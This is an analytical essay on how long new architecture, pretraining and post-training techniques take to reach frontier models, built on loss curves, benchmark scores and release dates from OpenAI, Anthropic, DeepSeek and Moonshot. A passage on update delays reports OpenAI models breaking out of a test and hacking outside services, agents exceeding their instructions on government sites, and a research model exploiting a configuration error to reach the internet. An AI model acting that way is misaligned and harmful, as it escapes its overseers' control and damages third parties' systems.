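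Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. According to Kimi's announcement, it combines Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, with Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from October 2025. The lag for Kimi Delta Attention, measured from Kimi Linear to K3, was therefore about nine months.

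Attention Residuals became public in March 2026, four months before K3. Pretraining and post-training alone would take about that long, so Moonshot had probably already decided to use them by then. According to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, the company hasn't disclosed how many chips it used for K3, which kind, or how many tokens it trained on, so outsiders can't calculate the run's length as they can for V3. The same article reports that K3's changes made training almost 2.5 times as efficient, which suggests how much can depend on a single design freeze.

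The table summarizes the cases. Its entries for every model except V3 are based on an assumed three-month run followed by one to three months of post-training and release work.

| Technique and model | Total lag (months) | V and W together | W alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | Up to 6 | 0–4 |
| Muon, Kimi K2 | 7 | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| Muon, DeepSeek-V4 | 16 | 11–13 | 3–10 |
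| Hyper-connections, DeepSeek-V4 | 19 | 13–15 | Unknown, probably short |
| Engram, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 2–4 | 0–3 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, Kimi K3 | 9 | 3–5 | 0–5 |
| Attention Residuals, Kimi K3 | 4 | About 0 | About 0 |

Muon at DeepSeek is the only case where the wait for the next run probably lasted several months. In most of the others, waiting could account for anywhere from almost none of the lag to about half of it. The records are consistent with the 38 percent in the first illustration, but also with a much smaller share. Hyper-connections are the clearest evidence that a long lag doesn't imply a long wait.

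### Techniques a lab could have used but declined

Some techniques miss a run because the lab decides against them, as Meta did with mixture-of-experts for Llama 3. Google had trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters by 2021, and Mistral AI released a widely used open one in December 2023. Meta still made Llama 3 a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, the team chose this design to make training as stable as possible. The largest version came out in July 2024, and Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025.

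Meta adopted the technique more than four years after Google's 2021 model, but very little of that delay can have been spent waiting for the next run. Meta could have adopted it in Llama 3 and chose not to. Once Meta changed its mind, it still needed a new run, but the two releases were only nine months apart. More frequent runs would have brought the change forward by several months at most, unless they had also led Meta to change its mind sooner.

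Meta's caution had some basis, since DeepSeek had to stop jumps in V4's loss with remedies that Llama 3's run didn't need. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the way the model assigned tokens to experts seemed to make those values worse. It used slightly older weights to choose experts and capped the values inside each expert. Both remedies worked, though DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why.

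Staying dense may also have made other techniques harder to adopt. The doubts about Muon in *Dion* concerned Llama 3's design in particular, because its matrices are very large. A lab that turns down one technique can lengthen V for another.

The waiting-time formula needs an extra term for refusals. Suppose a lab accepts a proven technique at each freeze with probability p. It then passes over (1 − p)/p freezes on average before using it, and the average wait becomes

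T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

With p = 1/2 and yearly freezes, the expected wait is 6 + 12 = 18 months. With a freeze every four months, it is 2 + 4 = 6 months. Caution adds much more delay when runs are rare, but only if the lab reconsiders the technique at each freeze with the same chance of adopting it. If the lab instead wants a year of evidence from other labs' models, doing its own runs more often won't make that evidence arrive sooner.

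Rare runs may also make labs more cautious, because each run then has to include many changes. DeepSeek changed V4's attention, optimizer and layer connections at once. According to its report, it also kept many components that it had already tested "to minimize risk," although this made the design more complicated. A lab with twice as many runs could make fewer changes in each and would more easily identify the change that caused a problem.

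### What outsiders can't see

These cases come almost entirely from labs that publish their designs, and the ones with usable dates are mostly from DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal too little about their current models for outsiders to calculate the lag for a single architectural change. They may have used some of these techniques before anyone published them, in which case the publication date doesn't indicate when the technique became ready.

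Even the open labs decide when to publish, so the lag between a technique's first public description and its release in a model can leave out earlier work. DeepSeek described stable hyper-connections, and Moonshot described Attention Residuals, only a few months before releasing models that used them. The teams must have worked on these techniques for some time before describing them.

Techniques that never reached a frontier model don't appear in the records. A lab might prove that a technique works, wait eight months for a freeze and by then have something better. Users would have gone without the first technique for those eight months, but the records wouldn't show that delay. Labs can drop methods quickly, as DeepSeek did when it left multi-token prediction out of V4.1-Flash's pretraining.

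The adoption lag at the large closed labs could be shorter or longer than at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The large labs have more chips, so they can probably start medium-sized runs more often and bring new techniques to their smaller models sooner. They also spend more on each flagship run, which gives them more reason to demand proof that a technique works before using it. That would lengthen V and could make waiting a smaller share of a longer lag.

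## OpenAI's base models from 2022 to 2026

Most of the case histories so far come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, because the large American labs rarely disclose which techniques their models use. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The figures show how much each base model improved on earlier ones, but they don't identify individual techniques. If techniques accumulate while a lab waits for its next run, the loss should stay flat for a long time and then fall sharply. OpenAI's loss roughly followed this pattern, although accumulated techniques are only one possible reason.

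### The published figures

OpenAI measured all the models on the same sample of its own code. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish took some thought, since the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives rounded values for the two oldest models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more exact values for several later models. Epoch AI lists the release dates from GPT-4 to o3.

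The last column is e^(−loss), a kind of average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

| Model | Date | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
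| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3. It stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz sees improvement resuming with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026, and notes that GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the fall in loss came after that.

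GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's staff said that each whole version number stood for roughly a hundredfold increase in scale, which would make GPT-4.5 about ten times the scale of GPT-4. The bigger model predicted code better. But o3, released two months later, had a higher loss, almost certainly because OpenAI built it on an older base model.

### METR's fit

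To measure the acceleration, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The size of the acceleration is fairly uncertain, and 机器之心 cites METR's range of about 4 to 10 times.

The fit excludes the internal model, so that model provides a rough check. Its loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2's, or about ten weeks of progress at the new rate. Post-training and safety testing could easily take that long, so the internal model would be close to the fitted line if OpenAI released it in late January 2027. The acceleration had shown no sign of ending by November.

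Progress was uneven, which the straight lines don't show. The first line averages the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with almost three years of very little change. That drop took at most 15 months, so it was at least about three times as steep as the line.

The research behind the acceleration also happened earlier than the release dates suggest. If pretraining takes three months and the remaining work takes one to three, as the previous section assumed, OpenAI froze GPT-5.5's design between late October and late December 2025, and GPT-6.2's between about mid-May and mid-July 2026.

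### Measurement problems

Part of the fall could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raises this concern about the shape of the curve, and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. Random noise alone is unlikely to produce such a trend, since OpenAI tests every model on the same text. The bigger risk is that newer models happen to suit that text. Ord points out that recent training focuses more on code, so newer models might improve more on code than on anything else.

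Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this objection on 19 open reasoning models. Ivanov calculated their base models' losses on nine datasets, grouped into code, web text and miscellaneous data. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and the calculation corrected for tokenizer differences. Losses on the three groups correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code does little harm.

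But these models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. So the correlation could be strong even if one lab's newest models had improved more on code than on other text.

GPT-4o's tokenizer also differs from GPT-4's, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a higher loss per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. A loss of 0.91 would become 0.91/0.95, or 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement on GPT-4, and the flat stretch would be partly due to the change of tokenizer.

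A tokenizer change is a much less likely explanation for the drop in loss in 2026. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19 percent more tokens to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without the model predicting the code any better. That would make the model slower and more expensive to run, so OpenAI would have little reason to do it.

METR also found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, had accelerated much less than the loss. A measurement artifact would explain this mismatch, but so would a slowdown in gains from post-training. Measurement problems may have exaggerated the acceleration but probably didn't create all of it.

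### Two years of stored research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that publicly known events explain most of the jump:

1. OpenAI tried for about two years to scale up pretraining and failed.
2. It solved these problems with a base model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
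3. By then OpenAI had much more computing power than its earlier runs had used. It could therefore train several larger models in quick succession, perhaps with overlapping runs.

gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for another run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The evidence for the second step is secondhand. gw links to a trending-topic page on X, so the description of Spud may not be in Brockman's own words.

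The dates fit reasonably well, but the sizes of the drops fit less well. Spud is probably the base of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next major release after March. If GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's 0.876, only about a fifth of the drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 had happened by then. Two years of research arriving at once should have produced a larger first drop.

This could fit gw's account in two ways. Spud may have been much smaller than GPT-4.5, in which case matching GPT-4.5's loss was already a large gain in efficiency. The later, larger runs could also have used the same backlog of techniques with more compute, so those techniques would still account for part of the later fall in loss. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes or training compute of these models, so outsiders can't check either possibility.

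Even if gw is right, part of the delay came from runs failing rather than from runs being rare. A new technique may not reach a model because the lab has no run scheduled, or because the run that should have included it failed. More frequent attempts would shorten the delay caused by failures only if some of them succeeded.

A lab can also use new techniques to make its models cheaper instead of lowering their loss, so a flat loss doesn't prove that techniques were held back until the next pretraining run. If OpenAI did this between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, users were benefiting from new techniques all along, through lower prices and faster answers.

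### Which models share a base

The loss figures give only partial evidence of how many base models OpenAI trained. Models with a shared base should have nearly the same loss, but models from separate runs can also have similar losses, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably did. The table separates what OpenAI or its staff reported from what outsiders inferred.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss | Reported by OpenAI |
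| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model | Inferred from the loss and from SemiAnalysis's research |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 descend from that base | Inferred by SemiAnalysis and from an informal experiment |
| GPT-5.2 has a different base | Inferred from the same experiment; SemiAnalysis may disagree |
| Spud brought together two years of research | Attributed to Brockman by gw |
| GPT-5.5 uses Spud | Inferred from the dates |
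| GPT-6.2 has a newer base than GPT-5.5 | Inferred from the large drop in loss |
| The internal model has a newer base than GPT-6.2 | Uncertain; continued pretraining might explain the smaller drop |

If the first three inferences are right, OpenAI released models built on one base for about a year and a half, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Other kinds of training greatly improved the models' abilities in that time. A technique that needed a new base model could reach users only through a model built on a different base, such as GPT-4.5.

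### More compute and AI-assisted research

OpenAI's computing power grew quickly in 2026. A forum post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, predicted that training compute would keep growing until that year, when labs would complete gigawatt-scale sites such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI carried out its largest run so far, for GPT-6 Astra, at its Texas site.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how much compute alone could lower loss. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's scale, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. At that rate, lowering loss by a further 0.115 to match GPT-6.2 would take about 3.4 more tenfold increases, or roughly 2,400 times the compute. The capacity of the largest AI data center, which doubles about every seven months, grew only eightfold in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2.

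This estimate depends heavily on the tokenizer. With the 5 percent correction from the earlier example, GPT-4's loss becomes 0.96, the gain from GPT-4.5's extra scale becomes about 0.08, and the required increase shrinks to about 25 times. GPT-4.5 may also have used its compute inefficiently, which would make extra compute look less valuable than it is. Even so, more compute probably explains only part of the fall.

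OpenAI's own account also points to better methods. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post suggests that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could arrive as soon as 2027. The word "similar" implies that such advances contributed to the fall in 2026, though it doesn't show whether they were new or had been known earlier but not yet used.

If the techniques were new, AI systems may have helped to find them. This is more plausible for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's design was probably frozen early enough that its designers could use only the AI systems of 2025.

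Direct evidence is scarce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The explanations predict different things, and OpenAI could test them with data it probably has:

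| Explanation | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Stored research | Methods improved steadily before 2026 but entered models late; the fall slows once the backlog runs out | Dates on which OpenAI proved each technique |
| More compute | Loss falls in line with training compute | Training compute for each model |
| AI-assisted research | Methods began to improve faster around 2025 or 2026, and continue to | Results of small test runs from each year |
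| Measurement artifact | The fall is much smaller on other text | Loss per character on several kinds of text |

Raschka has asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods, but it couldn't show whether those methods were old or new.

Small test runs could show why the flagship improved when it did. OpenAI could train one small model with its best methods from early 2023, another with those from early 2024 and so on, using the same compute each time. If the loss of these models fell steadily through 2024 and 2025 while the flagship's stayed flat, techniques were accumulating that the flagship did not yet use. If it fell quickly only from late 2025, researchers had started to find better methods faster. If it barely changed, most of the flagship's improvement came from scale.

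### Anthropic's loss curve

Another lab's losses can help test these explanations, because if OpenAI's acceleration came only from its own backlog, other labs should not show a matching one. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while arguing that the measure has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare the shapes of the two labs' curves but not their heights, because each lab uses its own data and units.

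| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| First internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
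| Second internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Third internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's curve also has steps. Three Sonnet models in a row had the same loss, and Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same loss as each other. Each group probably shares a base model, but this is an inference from the losses. The steps are smaller than OpenAI's, and Anthropic had no flat stretch of nearly three years.

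Percentages remove the difference in units but not the difference in text, so they allow only a cautious comparison. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023. By early 2025, Anthropic's loss had fallen 11 percent, while o3's was only about 1 percent below GPT-4's. By November 2026, loss for released models had fallen a total of 24 percent at Anthropic and 16 percent at OpenAI. Claude 1 was weaker than GPT-4 and had more room to improve. Still, the comparison fits the idea that OpenAI was partly catching up on improvements it had missed.

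机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on November 9. With the later date, the decline in loss among released models sped up only slightly, from about 7 percent a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview to about 9 percent a year between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. The internal models' loss fell much faster, by 5.5 percent in the three months from August to November. OpenAI's loss has been falling at nearly the same pace since its breakpoint.

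Three internal models are too few to establish a trend. But if Anthropic did speed up in late 2026, OpenAI's backlog can't be the reason, so a shared cause, such as AI-assisted research or techniques that spread between labs, becomes more likely. Anthropic could also have had a smaller backlog of its own.

Larger runs don't seem to be the main cause at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That threshold is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in models' abilities over the past few years to better algorithms.

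Smaller runs are also easier to repeat. Training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, so the same cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days. A lab that can train a frontier model with a run of this size has less reason to wait a year between runs, although it still needs a great deal of compute for experiments and reinforcement learning.

### How much the techniques had to wait

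OpenAI's record moderately supports the idea that techniques enter base models in batches. The long flat stretch, the later fall, the description of Spud and Anthropic's smaller steps all fit this idea. But the record is much weaker evidence of how long any technique took to enter a base model after researchers had proved it.

If techniques had become ready at a steady rate over two years, and all of them had entered Spud, the average wait would have been 12 months. The true average is probably lower, because some of those two years went into making the techniques work at scale, and some techniques may have entered smaller or cheaper models earlier.

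The wait for new techniques to enter a base model also seems to have become much shorter in 2026. GPT-6.2 almost certainly had a newer base than GPT-5.5, and the internal model may have had an even newer one. If so, OpenAI produced two new base models in the seven months after GPT-5.5, or one about every three and a half months, and a new technique would have waited less than two months on average. A backlog of research therefore explains the start of OpenAI's acceleration better than its continuation through November, because a new backlog had much less time to build up.

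## What post-training and inference changes deliver between runs

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between March 2023 and December 2025, but its models became much better at math and programming. Post-training and inference changes probably account for most of that improvement. The fourth premise, that labs can make these changes without waiting for a new pretraining run, is largely true. But the changes have their own delays, and researchers disagree about how much they can improve any one base model.

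### How a lab updates a model without a new base

The method that has mattered most is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by a forecasting group, describes OpenAI's reasoning training as some combination of this method and fine-tuning on high-quality data. A simplified round goes like this:

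1. The model writes eight attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers. Two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0, so the average is 0.25.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights according to how far each attempt was from the average: +0.75 for the right ones and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two successful attempts.
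4. The lab repeats this with a great many other problems.

The method doesn't require anyone to write out the correct reasoning, so labs can use it on a large scale wherever answers are easy to check. They use fine-tuning for qualities that are harder to check, such as tone. Distillation trains one model on another's answers and can pass abilities on to smaller, cheaper models. GPT-5 mini scored 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in August 2025, two points more than o1, OpenAI's best model eight months earlier. OpenAI hasn't said how much distillation contributed to that score.

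Inference changes are quicker still. The programmer Simon Willison ran Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at two reasoning settings, and the same weights produced 5,311 tokens at one and 31,477 at the other. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that switches between quick answers and longer reasoning depending on the question. A lab that halves its cost per token can also let a model write twice as much for the same money. Tools such as a search engine let a model look up facts it never learned in pretraining.

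For a full post-training update, a lab also has to collect problems and build programs to grade the answers before training, then test the result for safety afterward. Open developers have finished the training itself quickly, in nine days for Olmo 3 and 13.3 days for the K2 Team's flagship. For leading labs, the time between updates is a better guide to how long the whole process takes. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 124 days and replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet 125 days later. DeepSeek updated its reasoning model R1 after 128 days, and Moonshot followed Kimi K2 with K2 Thinking after 117. A large update to an existing base therefore seems to have taken about four months in 2024 and 2025, though a lab that worked on several updates at once could have spent longer on each.

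### Gains on an unchanged base

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of how much an update can improve a model. Their pretraining losses were almost identical. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's response to OpenAI, gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI as 127 and 149. Epoch AI gives them 128 and 147 on the original index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On both versions, the gain over the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 was larger than the frontier's usual gain in a year.

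Earlier progress came much more from pretraining. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.08 and their score on Epoch AI's index rose by 7 points. The much larger GPT-4.5 scored 137, nine points more than GPT-4o but ten fewer than o3, which had a worse base model and much more reasoning training.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The rest is hard to attribute because o3 also generates far more text before it answers. Epoch AI found that o3's predecessor, o1, far outperformed GPT-4o on science and math tests without using much more training compute, so extra training compute wasn't the main cause of that earlier gain.

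The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but according to oaoage they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Most of the gain came with 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

Updates without reasoning training improved scores much less. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4o in August and November 2024, which together raised its score by 1.5 points. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the original, but that difference is within the margin of error for models of that age. The large gains between pretraining runs therefore came mainly from reasoning training, so they are weak evidence that post-training will always deliver as much.

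### The acceleration of 2024

The same method probably explains why overall AI progress sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is too.

April is a slightly odd date, because the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September. A sudden jump in scores could explain the gap. Suppose the best score rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points and then rose by 15 points a year. Two straight lines fitted to those scores and required to meet would do so 3/(15 − 8) = 0.43 years before the jump, in April. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared.

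Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the link to reasoning models more directly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on the ECI, METR's time horizon, a set of math tests and WeirdML (a set of unusual programming tasks), then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

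Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions labs have not trained much for. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on math and programming, where computers can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

The study couldn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of inference compute, because labs introduced them within a few months of one another. This hardly matters for the fourth premise, since none of the three techniques needs a new base model.

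Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The 6-point figure probably understates pretraining's contribution, because labs now turn their best base models into reasoning models, which removes them from the non-reasoning group.

### How often updates reach users

OpenAI's releases from May 2024 to November 2025 show how much faster updates can arrive than new base models. All six models in the table may share GPT-4o's base model. The scores come from Epoch AI.

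| Model | Release | Days since previous model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | | 128.3 | |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 122 | 135.2 | 6.9 |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 96 | 142.3 | 7.0 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 120 | 146.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | 150.3 | 0.3 |

The average interval was 110 days. By the waiting-time formula, a post-training technique that became ready at a random time would have waited about 55 days for the next release to begin its training, if those starts were equally far apart. A technique that needed a new base model would have waited about five months if GPT-4.5 counts as an opportunity, and nine or ten months if it doesn't. Both of these estimates for new base models assume that GPT-5.2 had one, and they use release dates in place of design-freeze dates. DeepSeek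 similarly released at least five updated models between V3 and V4, although some of those updates also included continued pretraining.

In 2026 the difference became smaller. OpenAI's leading releases from March to September were 61 days apart on average, but after GPT-5.5 it also seems to have produced a new base model about every three and a half months. That is fewer than two releases per base, compared with as many as six before. Anthropic's leading releases from May to September were only 32 days apart. The pressure to update often has also grown. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, while no model since has held it for much more than three months.

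### What can delay an update

A lab can't change a model's post-training continuously, because each large reinforcement learning run takes weeks or months and changing the method partway through can spoil the run. A technique that misses one run may have to wait for the next, though this wait is usually shorter than the wait for a new pretraining run.

Labs must also repeat much of their post-training work on each new base model. GPT-4.5 had a better base than o1, which had come out two months earlier, but without reasoning training it scored five points lower. If reasoning training takes two months and a new base arrives every three and a half months, the lab spends more than half of its time bringing new bases up to the standard of the old ones. It can reuse the problems and grading programs, which makes later rounds easier, but it still has to run the training and check the results.

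Safety concerns are a growing cause of delay, and they affect reinforcement learning more than pretraining because a model in reinforcement learning may run code and use tools, while in pretraining it only predicts text. A mistake in the lab's security can therefore let the model act on other people's computers. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services.

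According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. A run that used nearly all its compute on monitored attempts could therefore take up to a fifth longer on the same chips.

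OpenAI's two-week training pause didn't stop its next release. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. Later that month, OpenAI halted training of its latest models again after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected more.

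Two days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had already trained. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company thought it was also too likely to act without authorization. The head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI resumed frontier training in October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) links the halt in training to another incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

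None of these delays was related to the timing of pretraining runs. Pauses of a few weeks are short compared with a wait of several months for a new base model, but they can take up much of the time between updates when a lab releases a model every two months.

### Whether reasoning training reached Anthropic a year late

A technique can also spread slowly when nothing in the training schedule stands in its way. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that this happened to reasoning training, in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024. The argument starts from the scores of individual labs:

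1. The frontier sped up about twofold in 2024 because OpenAI did. OpenAI's models then led for a while, so their trend and the frontier's were nearly the same.
2. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024. They did so in late 2025, also by about a factor of two.
3. Each lab therefore sped up once. If a second, separate cause had added to the first, progress should now be about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.
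4. The simplest explanation is that both labs sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so about a year later.

Epoch AI's scores fit the first two steps fairly well. OpenAI gained about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and 17.5 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic gained 11.5 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.3 a year from there to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, so its rate of gain barely changed in 2024. It then gained six points in under four months with Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 20 a year, but the period is short and each score could be wrong by two or three points.

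Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in February 2025, five months after o1-preview, so it can't have learned of the method a year late. If nostalgebraist is right, the delay came in scaling the method up. Anthropic may have lacked compute or enough problems with checkable answers, or it may have had other priorities.

A delay of about a year would be as long as many of the lags for architectural techniques at DeepSeek and Moonshot, which ranged from 4 to 19 months, but none of it would have been spent waiting for a pretraining run. This would suggest that much of the lag for architectural techniques also has causes other than waiting for a run.

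There are at least two other explanations of Anthropic's acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws a graph from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and finds that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fits the data quite well. Mythos models are larger than Opus models and almost certainly needed a new pretraining run. On this account, the new base model caused the jump, and Anthropic's use of Mythos for its own research may have caused part of the faster growth that followed.

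Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, puts more weight on the help AI gives researchers. He argues that METR's assessment, taken at face value, means AI already speeds up AI research much more than expected. But assistance would have to be very strong to double the rate of progress by itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making every employee four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.75, and describes even that fourfold gain as very unlikely.

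If the acceleration really began in late 2025, nostalgebraist's account fits the months before Mythos better than the other two. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so neither its base model nor researchers' use of it can easily explain Opus 4.5. For later models, all three causes may have contributed.

### How far post-training can take one base model

Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness the intelligence from pretraining implies that each base model limits how much those methods can achieve. Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect this. If a model tries a problem eight times and fails every time, all the attempts score 0, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

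Suppose a lab allows 64 attempts per problem. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 6 percent chance of solving it at least once, while one that solves it once in a hundred tries has a 47 percent chance. A somewhat better base model can therefore make many more problems usable for training. The set of usable problems can also grow during training, because a model that learns from easier problems may begin to solve harder ones.

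OpenAI's record is consistent with diminishing returns. The gains in the table above fell from about 7 points per release to 4.5, then 3.2, then 0.3. If all six models share a base, OpenAI may have got most of what it could from that base by late 2025. But OpenAI may have designed GPT-5.1 for improvements that the index doesn't measure, and the uncertainty in the model's score is several times as large as its 0.3-point gain.

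Tests without written reasoning also show how much a model's abilities depend on its base model. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long a task models can complete when they must answer immediately. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. The task length models can handle this way has doubled about once a year, while an earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning found a doubling every 182 days. Over two years, that is a fourfold increase without written reasoning and a sixteenfold increase with it. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

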